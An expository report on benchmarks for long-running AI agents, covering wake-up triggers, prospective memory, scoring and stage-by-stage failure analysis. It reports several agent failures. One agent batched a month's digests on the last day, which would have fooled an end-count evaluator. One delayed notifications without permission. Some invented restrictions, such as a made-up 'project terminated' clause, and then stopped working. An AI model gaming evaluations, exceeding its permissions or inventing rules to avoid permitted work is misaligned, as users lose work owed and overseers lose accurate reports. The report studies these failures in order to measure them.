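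### ReLiveGym: duties that last for weeks

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on eight duties lasting two weeks to two months. It replayed real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts, all dated after the models' training data. At each simulated moment, the agent could see only what was public by then.

| Duty | Length | When the agent earns credit |
|---|---|---|
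| Warn that a price on a prediction market is about to jump | 4 weeks | In the 24 hours before the jump |
| Forecast the answers to 60 public questions | 31 days | At every moment until each question closes |
| Report that a public question has been settled | 45 days | Most at the moment it is settled, less if early or late |
| Recommend Reddit posts that will become popular | 30 days | In full at posting, falling to nothing after 6 hours |
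| Deliver a digest of yesterday's popular posts | 30 days | Once a day |
| Report the prices of three assets | 14 days | Once an hour |
| Enter companies' financial filings in a web form | 2 months | Before the New York Stock Exchange next opens |
| Protect a trading account after each trade or margin call | 14 days | Within 2 hours of a trade or 4 hours of a margin call |

The third duty includes its own no-event cases, because 33 of the 60 questions stay open throughout each 45-day run. Any report that one of these 33 has been settled is a false alarm.

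Jin and colleagues compared three trigger mechanisms:

- **Sleep.** The agent chooses how long to sleep, and the harness wakes it afterwards.
- **Watcher.** The agent writes a small program that looks for the event and returns control to the model when it finds something.
- **Cron.** The harness wakes the agent on a basic schedule that the agent can't remove, such as once a day for the digest. The agent can add more wake-ups.

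The researchers had already made part of the timing decision by using cron, so this doesn't test only the model's judgement. The setup does resemble what a company would do with a daily digest.

No trigger was best everywhere. The table shows average on-time accuracy for four combinations of model and duty.

| Model and duty | Sleep | Watcher | Cron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, daily digest | 42% | 82% | 96% |
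| GPT-5.6 luna, company filings | 10% | 76% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, hourly prices | 57% | 99.8% | 37% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, trading account | 90% | 66% | 72% |

A watcher suits the hourly prices because the agent can write a program that fetches and reports them without calling the model again. Cron worked badly for forecasting because agents woke most often with it and kept pushing their forecasts towards "certainly yes" or "certainly no".

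Sometimes an agent timed its wake-up very well. In one run with sleep, GPT-5.6 terra was monitoring a market on US interest rates and had information that new employment figures were due. It slept from midnight until 13:40, then warned that the price would fall. The price began falling at 13:41. A run of GPT-5.6 luna with cron woke at its usual 12:05, predicted a rise, and didn't wake again until 18:05. It could have added a wake-up for the employment figures but never did.

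### How individual runs failed

In one run with sleep, Claude Haiku delivered its daily digest for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day. If this had worked, an evaluator who only counted digests at the end of the month would have found the full number. The agent knew when the test would end because the instructions gave the date. The mailbox agent has no end date, so it might have kept sleeping.

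In one run, a Qwen agent using cron woke every time it was due to recommend Reddit posts, but did nothing. A heartbeat sent at the end of each wake-up would have arrived on schedule all month, even though the agent's attendance was zero.

An agent in another cron run decided on its own to "wait until more comments are settled before notification", and missed notifications as a result. Waiting would give a better idea of which posts were popular, but nobody had given the agent permission to delay notifications to make them more accurate. An evaluator who looked for forgotten instructions would misread this failure, since the agent had considered the notification and postponed it.

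On the Reddit duty, agents that could sleep also often picked an interval at the start and kept it, even when it worked poorly. Their weekly median interval changed by less than an hour. One Qwen run woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. A post scores no points after six hours, so with 12-hour gaps, half the posts were already too old when the agent first saw them.

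Some agents missed work because each run had a fixed budget and ended when the agent had spent it. On the Reddit duty with cron, Claude Haiku's runs covered only 23% of the month on average. Cost and score were almost unrelated across the combinations of model and trigger.

### Why repeated runs differ so much

Jin and colleagues ran each combination of model and trigger three to six times. For the five strongest models on each duty, they then split the variation in scores among the model, the trigger, how well a particular model suits a particular trigger, and differences between repeated runs of the same combination. Differences between repeated runs made up the largest share on all eight duties.

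The other parts still mattered. The model accounted for 44% of the variation in reporting settled questions, and the trigger accounted for 31% in both duties that required a web browser. On the Reddit duty, 38% of the variation came from how well particular models and triggers suited each other.

Some of the difference between runs is luck with single events, which a longer test would average out. But when an agent sleeps for three weeks, it misses about 20 digests because of one decision, so those misses aren't independent evidence. An evaluator can therefore learn little more from a month of 30 digests than from a single trial. To learn how often an agent abandons its task, the evaluator needs more runs rather than longer ones.

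Three to six runs are too few to reliably detect a serious failure that occurs in one run in ten. The chance of missing it entirely is 73% with three runs (0.9³) and 53% with six. An evaluator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

An average score can hide bad runs. With sleep, GPT-5.6 luna averaged 68% on the hourly prices, but the standard deviation was 43 points, so some runs must have gone far worse than others. A company that installs the agent gets one run, not the average, so the evaluator should also report the worst run. On this duty, the typical spread between runs was 27.5 points with sleep and only 4.7 with cron, which wakes the agent on a fixed schedule.

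Running several copies of an agent can also help. Jin and colleagues started three agents at once, accepted work only from the one with the best record so far, and dropped weaker ones on the second and seventh days. This raised the average score on the Reddit duty in all six combinations they tried, for about 1.6 times the cost. The method depends on early feedback, which Reddit provides within a day. A support mailbox often provides none, because a customer who hears nothing may just leave.

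ReLiveGym has no results for the strongest models, which Jin and colleagues left out because of their cost. A related test, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models. It gave eleven frontier models 100 tasks in simulated offices, where each agent turn takes 30 simulated seconds. The best, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three, so results still differ widely between runs. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. The test covers a single workday and focuses on judgement among colleagues, so it doesn't show whether these models would keep watch for a month.

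### Why a score has to name the harness

On the hourly prices, with a watcher, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 99.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 89%. With cron, Gemini averaged 37% and Haiku 97%. Which model has better attendance therefore depends on the harness, so an attendance score should be reported with both the model and the harness.

Besides the trigger, the harness's instructions can affect when an agent wakes. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions a coding harness gives its model about how long to sleep. They tell the model not to poll when the harness will wake it anyway, and warn that sleeping for 60 seconds at a time during an eight-minute job wastes money. A model that polls rarely in this harness may be following those instructions, and could behave differently without them.

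Hunt and colleagues propose a benchmark called WaitBench that would hold the model fixed and vary the harness, whereas most agent benchmarks do the reverse. It would count missed, false and duplicate wake-ups and measure the delay between an event and the agent's return to work. Each result would come with a description of what stays running during a wait, what survives a restart and how a wake-up reaches the agent. WaitBench is still a design, and the simulations described above are pilots for it.

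If the company changes the mailbox agent's trigger, schedule or standing instructions, it should test attendance again even if the model is the same. It should also keep its monitor running after a good result, because tests can miss faults that occur in use. ReLiveGym's clock stops while the model is thinking, so slow responses can't make an agent late. SentinelBench runs in real time, but it starts the agent in an account that is already open. Neither test is designed to check what happens when a software update erases a timer or a password expires, and either fault could stop an agent that had passed both tests.

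## Testing whether postponed tasks are done when due

On Thursday the mailbox agent wakes every 15 minutes, as it should, and finds new messages to answer each time. During one of those runs it also has to remember the parcel report, which none of the new messages mention. This takes what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later while busy with something else.

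Dismukes, in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (2006), describes three features of prospective memory tasks: a person intends to act later, other activities fill the delay, and nothing explicitly prompts the person when the moment comes. People who forget to act can usually still say what they meant to do if asked. An evaluator who asks an agent "What did you promise this customer?" is therefore testing recall, because the question is a prompt. To separate the two abilities, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *TriggerBench*, pair each test of prospective memory with a matched test of ordinary recall. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to agent design, separating how an agent maintains its intentions from how it decides to act on them.

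### Forgotten intentions in people

Psychologists distinguish event-based tasks ("when the warehouse answers, tell the customer") from time-based ones ("report by 17:00"). *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein and McDaniel, 1990) introduced a laboratory test of event-based tasks, in which people had to perform an action whenever a target event occurred. People's scores on this test had no reliable relation to their scores on three ordinary memory tests. *Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues, 1995) compared the two kinds of task. Older adults did worse than younger ones when they had to act every ten minutes, but not when they had to act whenever a particular word appeared. The researchers proposed that time-based tasks depend more on people remembering the intention without a prompt.

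Experts forget too. Dismukes counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which investigators named crew error as a cause. A forgotten routine step played a central part in five of them. In 1994, for example, a crew at LaGuardia didn't switch on the heating that keeps ice out of the airspeed sensors. They saw strange readings, abandoned the takeoff at high speed and ran off the runway.

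Pilots normally remember such steps because each one cues the next. The risk of forgetting rises when something changes the order, as when slush on the taxiway makes a crew wait to set the flaps. The mailbox agent faces a similar risk if it usually writes to a customer as soon as it closes a case, but this time has to wait for the warehouse.

Dismukes also reports an experiment on when a reminder helps. Participants answered questions in blocks, and another block sometimes interrupted the one they were working on. They had to remember to go back to the unfinished block afterwards, and did so 48% of the time. A reminder at the start of the interruption raised this to 65%, but so did a four-second blank screen. The message "End of interruption", shown when it was time to go back, raised it to 90%.

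Laboratory tasks like these are very different from daily life, so Rendell and Craik (2000), in *Virtual week and actual week*, created a board game called Virtual Week. In the version that *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* describes, each circuit of the board is a day from 07:00 to 22:00 with ten tasks, such as taking medication at breakfast or phoning a friend at 17:00. Rendell and Craik found that younger adults did better in the game, but older adults generally did better at very similar tasks in real life. A simulated week can therefore rank people in the wrong order, and it may do the same with agents.

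### How PM-Bench works

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted Virtual Week for language models. Their simulated week has 80 decision points, 10 to 13 a day:

1. In the morning the agent reads the day's plan, which might include "Send the library email at 11:50".
2. At each decision point it reads a short scene and a menu of actions. The menu mixes open tasks with decoys, under labels such as "task_22" that change every day.
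3. The agent may query any of 11 hidden channels, including the clock, the email inbox and an appointment portal.
4. It chooses one of three ways to continue the scene and selects any tasks that are due now.

In one scene, the agent is making breakfast and can pour coffee, open a note or check the window. The menu of tasks includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. The intake form may be a real task, but the agent should wait until the portal has posted the form.

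The week contains 83 tasks. Two are cancelled, and the other 81 count towards the score. The cue comes from the scene itself for 42 of these, from the clock for 24, and from another hidden channel for 15. Seven tasks are announced on an earlier day. Messages during the week reschedule six tasks and replace the cue for three. Before using the week, Liu and Gabriel ran a program that checked every necessary channel and confirmed that an agent could do every task on time.

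The agent's instructions include the line "If you are unsure, you may still act; that is allowed." This wording probably encourages some false alarms, and a company could word its own instructions differently.

### Scoring one step

Suppose three tasks are due at the same step: sending a budget note, responding to a rescheduled call and checking in with a manager. The agent sends the note and does something irrelevant, but does neither of the other tasks. The note counts as one true positive (TP), the irrelevant action as one false positive (FP) and the missed tasks as two false negatives (FN).

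Precision is the share of the agent's actions that were due, TP ÷ (TP + FP), which is 1/2 here. Recall is the share of due tasks that the agent did, TP ÷ (TP + FN), or 1/3. An agent could get perfect recall by selecting everything on the menu, and could avoid every false alarm by never acting. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

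For this step, F1 is 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 2), or 40%. PM-Bench adds up the three counts over the whole week before applying the formula and calls the result Set-F1.

Under this rule, a late action counts as a false positive, as Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) point out in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* The task has already counted as a miss at the step when it was due, so doing it late produces two errors instead of the one for never doing it. An agent that never sent the parcel report would therefore score better than one that sent it at 17:04.

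### Results for eight models

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups, once each. In the to-do setup, the agent rewrites a short list of pending tasks at every step. A heartbeat is a periodic reminder to consider checking the hidden channels. The agent either turns the heartbeat on itself or receives it automatically. In the team setup, three helpers suggest queries and tasks, and a coordinator decides. The two voting setups reuse the team's evidence, but the helpers decide by vote.

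The table shows the average Set-F1 and the share of three difficult kinds of task that agents did on time. The last column combines the published results for the separate channels.

| Setup | Set-F1 | Announced on an earlier day | Changed during the week | Cue in a hidden channel other than the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 3.3% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 1.7% |
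| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 32.1% | 44.4% | 10.8% |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 15.8% |
| Team with coordinator | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| Team, majority vote | 37.2% | 17.9% | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Team, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 16.1% | 23.6% | 3.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with optional heartbeats, the highest score in the test. The paper's abstract gives its score as 65.1%, which is the average of all eight models in that setup.

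No setup scored above 50% on tasks from an earlier day or tasks that had changed. In one run, a message had moved a task to 11:00, when a routine medication was also due. The agent checked the clock and took the medication but did not do the other task. Tasks that depended on hidden channels were even harder. In another run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the channel for library holds, and nothing in the scene prompted it to.

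The optional heartbeat's lead over the to-do list depends on one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% without an aid to 71.9% with optional heartbeats. Without that model, the to-do list would lead 65.0% to 64.1%. Two of the eight models did best with no aid.

The to-do list could hold only five items, while the week has about 12 tasks a day. It identified each task by its menu label, which changed overnight. This may explain why the list didn't help with tasks from an earlier day. The result is weak evidence about complete lists with stable task names, such as a promise list that a company could maintain for its mailbox agent.

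### Counting the misses

The paper gives the false alarms for each setup but not the misses. An evaluator can work them out, because eight models with 81 tasks each had 648 tasks to do. If H is the number done on time, A the number of false alarms and F the Set-F1 for all eight runs pooled together, then:

F = 2H ÷ (H + 648 + A), so H = F × (648 + A) ÷ (2 − F)

For the to-do list, F is 62.8% and A is 134, which gives 358 tasks done on time and 290 misses. The misses include tasks the agent did late.

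| Setup | Misses (approximate) | False alarms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 290 | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 290 | 134 | 118 |
| Optional heartbeat | 250 | 178 | 130 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 270 | 422 | 172 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 254 | 489 | 203 |
| Team with coordinator | 374 | 273 | 1,661 |
| Team, majority vote | 339 | 655 | 1,661 |
| Team, unanimous vote | 419 | 279 | 1,661 |

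The appendix has no miss counts to compare with these, but the paper's success rates provide a separate check on the count for the team with a coordinator. That team did 45.2% of the 336 tasks with a cue in the scene, 60.4% of the 192 that depended on the clock, and 5.0% of the 120 that depended on another channel. That makes 152 + 116 + 6 = 274 tasks done on time and 374 missed, which matches the formula.

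### Why more reminders and queries didn't help

Compared with no aid, the 30-minute heartbeat prevented about 36 misses but added 290 false alarms. Agents made only 97 more queries, so most of the extra false alarms probably didn't come from misreading what a channel showed. Agents may have treated the heartbeat as a sign that something was due, and the instructions allowed them to act when unsure. Liu and Gabriel didn't test this explanation separately.

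The nudge also differs from the "End of interruption" message that worked so well in Dismukes's experiment. That message appeared exactly when people had to go back to their task, whereas the heartbeat comes at fixed intervals whether or not anything is due, and it doesn't reveal any cues.

The team made about 16 times as many queries as an unaided single agent but missed more tasks. It did fewer than half of the tasks whose cue was in plain view, while unaided single agents did nearly 80%, judging by their figures. The coordinator had instructions to avoid speculative choices and to treat the helpers' warnings against a task as "strong caution", which may have made it too reluctant to act.

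The majority vote used the same evidence as the coordinator but did 20 of the 120 tasks whose cue was in a hidden channel other than the clock, while the coordinator did six. At least some of the coordinator's misses therefore came from poor decisions rather than missing information. But the vote also produced 655 false alarms, more than any other setup.

Queries also cost money, but Set-F1 doesn't count them. Di and colleagues, whose program for timing checks came up earlier, account for this by limiting the agent to between 10 and 168 queries per simulated week. Checking everything relevant would take about 209.

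### The price of a missed task

The optional heartbeat is better than the to-do list if a miss is more than 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as r, the errors total 134 + 290r for the to-do list and 178 + 250r for the optional heartbeat. These totals are equal at r = 1.1.

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Never acting | To-do list | Optional heartbeat |
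|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 162 | 207 | 241 |
| 0.5 | 324 | 279 | 303 |
| 1 | 648 | 424 | 428 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 714 | 678 |
| 20 | 12,960 | 5,934 | 5,178 |

The other six setups never have the lowest total penalty, because the optional heartbeat has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than any of them. If the penalty for a miss is less than about 0.37, an agent that never acts has the lowest total penalty, although its Set-F1 is zero.

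Set-F1 penalizes a miss more than a false alarm. Both count equally in the denominator, but a miss also removes a true positive from the numerator. With a fixed number of due tasks, avoiding one miss offsets (2 − F) ÷ F extra false alarms, where F is the score. At a score of 65% that is about 2.1, so anyone who ranks these setups by Set-F1 is treating a miss as roughly twice as bad as a false alarm. The ratio falls as the score rises, from 3 at 50% to 1.2 at 90%.

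A company with a support mailbox would rarely weight misses and false alarms that way. If the agent forgets the parcel report, the company may lose a customer, while a needless update takes the customer only a few seconds to read. For refunds, a false alarm may be worse than a miss, because a customer who has to wait will complain, but one who gets a refund by mistake may keep the money. The evaluator should therefore report misses and false alarms separately for each duty and let the company decide how to weight them. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026), which tests a structured store of intentions for small models on PM-Bench, does part of this by reporting false alarms and two kinds of miss alongside Set-F1.

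### How strongly a record should steer the agent

A harness can just display a list of open tasks, or it can use the list to instruct the agent or block its actions. Zhang, Kweon and Han compared these options in simulated purchasing projects. Over 44 turns, a user asks the agent to carry out steps such as selecting a vendor, often out of order, and changes the plan halfway through. The agent should do each step once, refuse steps that are cancelled or not yet possible, and repeat a finished step only if the user clearly orders it. The agent must write a code whenever it carries out a step, and a program checks for that code.

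The task state reached the agent in one of these ways:

- **Conversation only.** The agent rereads the plan and the conversation.
- **Own list.** The agent also writes and updates a list, which nobody checks.
- **Checklist.** The agent sees an accurate list of what is done, blocked or cancelled.
- **Instruction.** At each turn, the harness tells the agent what to do, for example that a step is already done.
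- **Gate.** The agent gets the same instruction, and the harness refuses any action that conflicts with its record.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning, in 128 projects with ten steps each.

| How the state reaches the agent | Projects with no error | Repeated steps | Omitted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 70 | 35 |
| Own list | 70% | 27 | 4 |
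| Checklist | 55% | 25 | 0 |
| Instruction | 84% | Not reported | 2 |
| Gate | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The checklist prevented skipped steps but not repeated ones. In one project, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to redo it. The agent replied that the checklist already marked the step as done, then redid it.

Some of the gaps depend on the scoring. The program counted a step as done even if the agent only quoted the step's code while refusing. Without those cases, the checklist rises to 79% and the agent's own list to 81%, so the advantage of the agent's own list nearly disappears. Step-by-step reasoning also narrowed the differences, raising the result with the conversation alone to 80%, compared with 95% for the gate.

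A gate can cause omissions when its record is wrong. Across 1,280 projects with different numbers of steps, the gate setup had 68 omissions. In 35 of them, the record wrongly showed a step as blocked, often because that step was still listed as waiting for another the user had cancelled. In another 17, the agent refused a step the harness had told it to do, in nine cases because of a "project terminated" clause it had made up. In the remaining 16, the agent wrote the wrong code or order number.

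Zhang, Kweon and Han also inserted errors into the gate's record. The project failed in all 12 cases where the only error was a step falsely marked as done. If the mailbox agent's record falsely listed the parcel report as sent, the harness would likewise show the agent no remaining tasks on Thursday.

The gate also depends on the component that works out which step a request refers to. When another model reworded the requests, that component's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%. This reduced the share of projects with no error from 100% to 78% with the gate, and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone.

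### When the record can't show what is due

The hard part of PM-Bench is recognising that a task has become due, and the ranking changes. The table shows averages over four runs of the same week. False actions include acting on a cancelled or outdated version of a task. Late work does not count as a miss.

| How the state reaches the agent | Qwen3-235B: missed | Qwen3-235B: false actions per run | Qwen3-235B: Set-F1 | Qwen3.6-35B: missed | Qwen3.6-35B: Set-F1 |
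|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42% | 12 | 67% | 43% | 63% |
| Own list | 37% | 6 | 71% | 44% | 66% |
| Checklist | 34% | 1 | 77% | 38% | 72% |
| Instruction | 25% | 21 | 71% | 36% | 72% |
| Gate that judges what is due | 28% | 19 | 70% | 56% | 55% |

The checklist nearly eliminated false actions by the larger model, because it showed what each task was waiting for. But it didn't make the agent look for those things, and the larger model still missed all 15 tasks whose cue was in a hidden channel other than the clock.

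Instructions led to fewer misses, but only 72% of the harness's notices that a task was due were correct, and the agent usually acted on them. Compared with the checklist, instructions prevented about seven misses per run and added about 20 false actions. They are therefore worth using only if a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false action.

The smaller model did worse with the gate than with no aid. The gate blocked about 22 actions per run, about 17 of which were due at that moment. A second version of the gate blocked only tasks its record listed as finished or cancelled, which brought Set-F1 back up to 66%.

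Each of the mailbox agent's duties needs different treatment. The payment record shows whether a refund has already gone out, so a gate can safely refuse a second one. Deciding whether the warehouse's vague email settles the question of the missing parcel takes judgement, so the harness should show the agent the open promise and let it decide. The deadline needs no judgement, so the harness can start a run at 16:00 on Thursday with the parcel report at the top of the prompt, which gives the agent an hour to send it.

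## Following an open matter from first sign to outcome

A run at 16:00 on Thursday helps only if the mailbox agent has already asked the warehouse about the parcel and understood the answer. A matter like this takes several days, and the agent can drop it at any step. The follow-through rate counts the matters that reached the end, so it can't show where the agent dropped the others.

Suppose two agents each promise 40 customers a report and deliver 22 of them on time.

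| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a report | 40 | 40 |
| Stored the deadline | 25 | 40 |
| Got an answer from the warehouse | 23 | 37 |
| Told the customer on time | 22 | 22 |

Agents A and B both have a follow-through rate of 55%. Agent A loses 15 promises because it never stores their deadlines, so it needs a better way to record promises. This wouldn't help agent B, which stores every deadline but leaves 15 customers waiting for an answer it already has. Counting how many matters reach each step is called stage scoring.

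### Six scores for one insurance bill

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used stage scoring to test assistants that look after a person's everyday affairs. It has eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 hidden matters, for a total of 192. The instructions list no tasks, so the agent has to find the problems in daily events and records. It also has to contact the people involved and get the user's approval before it commits to anything. Six systems went through every world three times, so each faced 576 matters.

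In one matter, a bank receipt shows that the user has paid an insurance premium, but the insurer later lists it as unpaid. The agent may consult both parties, but it needs the user's confirmation before making any final commitment. It must complete a protective action by Day 37. The last column shows how the benchmark's six scores apply to this case.

| Score | What the agent must do | Insurance case |
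|---|---|---|
| Source access | Open a relevant source or record | Open the insurer's records |
| Risk hypothesis | Identify the specific problem | Write that the insurer is treating a paid premium as unpaid |
| Grounded discovery | Base this on the required evidence | Have read both the receipt and the insurer's entry |
| Timely discovery | Do so within the response period | Reach this conclusion while there is still time to act |
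| Intervention | Get a suitable outside action accepted, with permission and in time | Submit the step the user approved and get a receipt |
| Outcome | Get feedback that this action worked | Get confirmation that the insurance is safe |

From the risk hypothesis onwards, each score requires the one before it. A saved note can show that the agent found a problem, but it never counts as an intervention.

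*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) had already scored searching, identifying and acting separately, using 1,000 office problems hidden in sets of about 80 documents. These scores don't depend on each other in this way. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 out of 1 for identifying problems, because its descriptions were too vague, but 0.19 for choosing the right action. The test ends once the agent has chosen an action, so it can't show whether the action would have worked. *π-BENCH* (2026) has to separate finding a user's unstated needs from completing the task, because its simulated user eventually states any need the agent missed, and the agent can then finish the task without having noticed that need itself.

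### Where Gemini and Grok drop matters

Success rates in OptionWorld ranged from 23.6% for Grok 4.6 to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how many matters Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok brought to each step, and what share that is of the matters that reached the step before.

| Step | Gemini: matters | Gemini: share of previous step | Grok: matters | Grok: share of previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
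| All matters | 576 | | 576 | |
| Source access | 504 | 88% | 500 | 87% |
| Risk hypothesis | 324 | 64% | 339 | 68% |
| Grounded discovery | 286 | 88% | 292 | 86% |
| Timely discovery | 277 | 97% | 289 | 99% |
| Intervention | 216 | 78% | 161 | 56% |
| Outcome | 177 | 82% | 136 | 84% |

Gemini's weakest step is recognising a problem after opening a relevant source. Grok is only slightly better at recognising problems, but its weakest step is acting on them. Grok found more problems in time than Gemini did, yet resolved 41 fewer.

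These rates give a rough idea of how much each system would gain by improving one rate at a time. Astra recognised 95% as many problems as it had opened sources for, and intervened in 88% of the matters it discovered in time. If Gemini matched Astra's recognition rate and kept its other rates, its success rate would rise from 31% to about 45%. Matching Astra's intervention rate instead would raise it only to 35%. Grok's success rate would rise from 24% to 33% with Astra's recognition rate, or to 37% with Astra's intervention rate. These estimates are optimistic, because the matters a system now drops may be harder to finish.

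Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, while the other five systems ran in a harness that started a new conversation each day and carried over saved notes, monitoring conditions and feedback. Of 275 matters that both Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro discovered in time, Astra resolved 262 and DeepSeek 207. A harness that keeps track of pending steps could account for some of that difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that separating the model's effect from the harness's would require running the same model in both harnesses.

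All 192 matters were solvable. The five systems that shared a harness made a combined 15 attempts at each one, and only 24 matters were not resolved in any of those attempts. The researchers then confirmed that each of those 24 could be resolved on its own.

### Failures with the facts in hand

In 1,038 of 2,096 failures (49.5%), the agent had obtained all the key facts before the deadline. It might have lost them afterwards, because the harness started a new conversation each day, so Zhang and colleagues searched the saved inputs from two runs of the five systems that shared a harness. In 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5%), the key facts were still in the last input the model received before the deadline. In those cases, a larger memory would not have given the model any key facts it lacked.

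*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found a similar gap in a simulated import business. Each week for 26 weeks, the agent ordered stock and wrote down its reasons, while hidden problems such as port congestion came and went. Four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began. But in scenarios with long disruptions, 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model correctly named a problem still ended with too little stock.

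That figure overstates how often the models failed to act. A shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier, and the models were more likely to notice a problem in weeks when it was severe. Acting more also isn't always better. Two of the four models spent so much on protection that they did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that didn't use any of the warning signs.

### Causes of abandonment

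Zhang and colleagues set aside 160 failures that came only from limits such as daily quotas, and labeled each of the other 1,936 with a single main cause. A language model proposed the labels, and human reviewers checked every one against the log.

| System | Success rate | Missing or unconnected information | Action not taken or not adjusted | Self-imposed restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 61.6% | 46.9% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
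| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3% | 18.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.3% | 10.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 35.8% | 24.9% | 12.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 13.7% | 47.7% | 22.3% |
| All failures | | 30.2% | 21.3% | 18.9% |

Another 21.3% of failures had no specific cause identifiable from the logs. The rest were mistakes about the state of a matter (6.4%) or mistakes in carrying out an action (2.0%).

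Fable and Qwen have almost the same success rate but tend to fail for different reasons. Fable more often lacked information, while Qwen more often refrained from acting. They also differed in which matters they resolved. Fable alone resolved 76, and Qwen alone resolved 74.

The benchmark's limits explain some of the missing information. Each world releases 68 to 71 records, but an agent may directly inspect only 46. In the shared harness, every run had reached this limit by Day 39. Agents could still get new facts with a tool that compares two records. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 35 failures where the agent lacked key facts and found that the tool would have supplied them in 15. A mailbox agent has no such inspection limit, so the 30.2% is a poor estimate of how often it would lack information.

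Failures to act often followed a temporary obstacle. In one case, Gemini detected that a food business had an inspection and a pickup at overlapping times. It tried to reach the contact about this on Day 10, but the contact was unavailable. The contact was available by Day 15, a week before the deadline, but Gemini never tried again.

Agents did much better when they received a reply with a clear next step. In 225 cases in the shared harness, agents got feedback on a specific detail to correct and had time to follow up before the deadline. They followed up in all 225 and resolved 200. A mailbox agent is therefore more likely to stop pursuing the parcel if the warehouse doesn't answer than if it answers "Please resend with the order number."

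Agents completed every step in 122 matters involving several parties: they understood the problem, consulted both parties, got the user's approval and acted before the deadline. Even so, 28 of these matters didn't reach the required outcome. One of the 28 concerned a letter that paused a mortgage payment, although the bank still planned to collect it in full. In the successful run, DeepSeek asked the responsible office to apply the pause, but in the failed run it treated the letter as settling the question and tried to pause the payment itself.

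### Restrictions that agents impose on themselves

A self-imposed restriction is a condition that the agent adds without any basis in the task and then uses as a reason to wait or stop. In one run, Qwen submitted a request for a rent review on Day 19. The system rejected it because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, although nothing in the rejection required one, and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". On Day 24, two days before the deadline, it reported that it hadn't retried because no such entry had arrived.

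The mistake persisted because of the note. On Day 19 the missing record was a guess, but on Day 24 Qwen treated it as a requirement. Someone who read only the Day 24 report would probably think the agent was being careful.

Agents may not correct such notes on their own. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes from earlier work and let them look up the original records behind two of them. One note recorded a ban on a type of discount that had driven customers away. A later record showed that the ban had been withdrawn, but nobody had updated the note. In the main experiment, six models looked up the record behind the ban in only 20% of trials. When the ban was out of date, they followed it 77% of the time.

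In all 32 trials where the models found the later record themselves, they followed it instead of the ban. They looked up the ban much more often when they could check four notes instead of two. In another version of the test with only two checks, a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit a possible action almost eliminated the error. Unlike Qwen's condition, this ban had once been valid, but one precaution could help with both. The harness can require every "wait" note to cite the message that imposed the wait and give a date for checking it again.

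Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when somebody corrects a false restriction. They gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly banned it from contacting anyone, when the real rule only banned commitments. The model asked a permitted question in 5 of 60 trials with the original note, 8 when the note was reworded without changing its meaning, and all 60 when the note was corrected. The model still obeyed real bans, making no attempt at contact in any of the 360 trials where contact was forbidden. The experiment measured only whether the model asked, not whether it finished the matter.

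### Restarting stalled work

In two other experiments, Zhang and colleagues restarted failed runs from a saved point, three times for each condition.

The first added missing facts to three of Gemini's failed runs. In two of them, successes rose from zero out of three to three out of three. The other had no confirmed successes, although the reviewers couldn't settle two of its three results.

The second used reminders in two cases where the agent already had the facts and understood the problem. A general reminder to review unfinished matters led to no qualifying action in six restarts. A specific reminder to consider following up, retrying or trying another approach led to action in one of three restarts in each case. With so few restarts, the difference could be due to chance.

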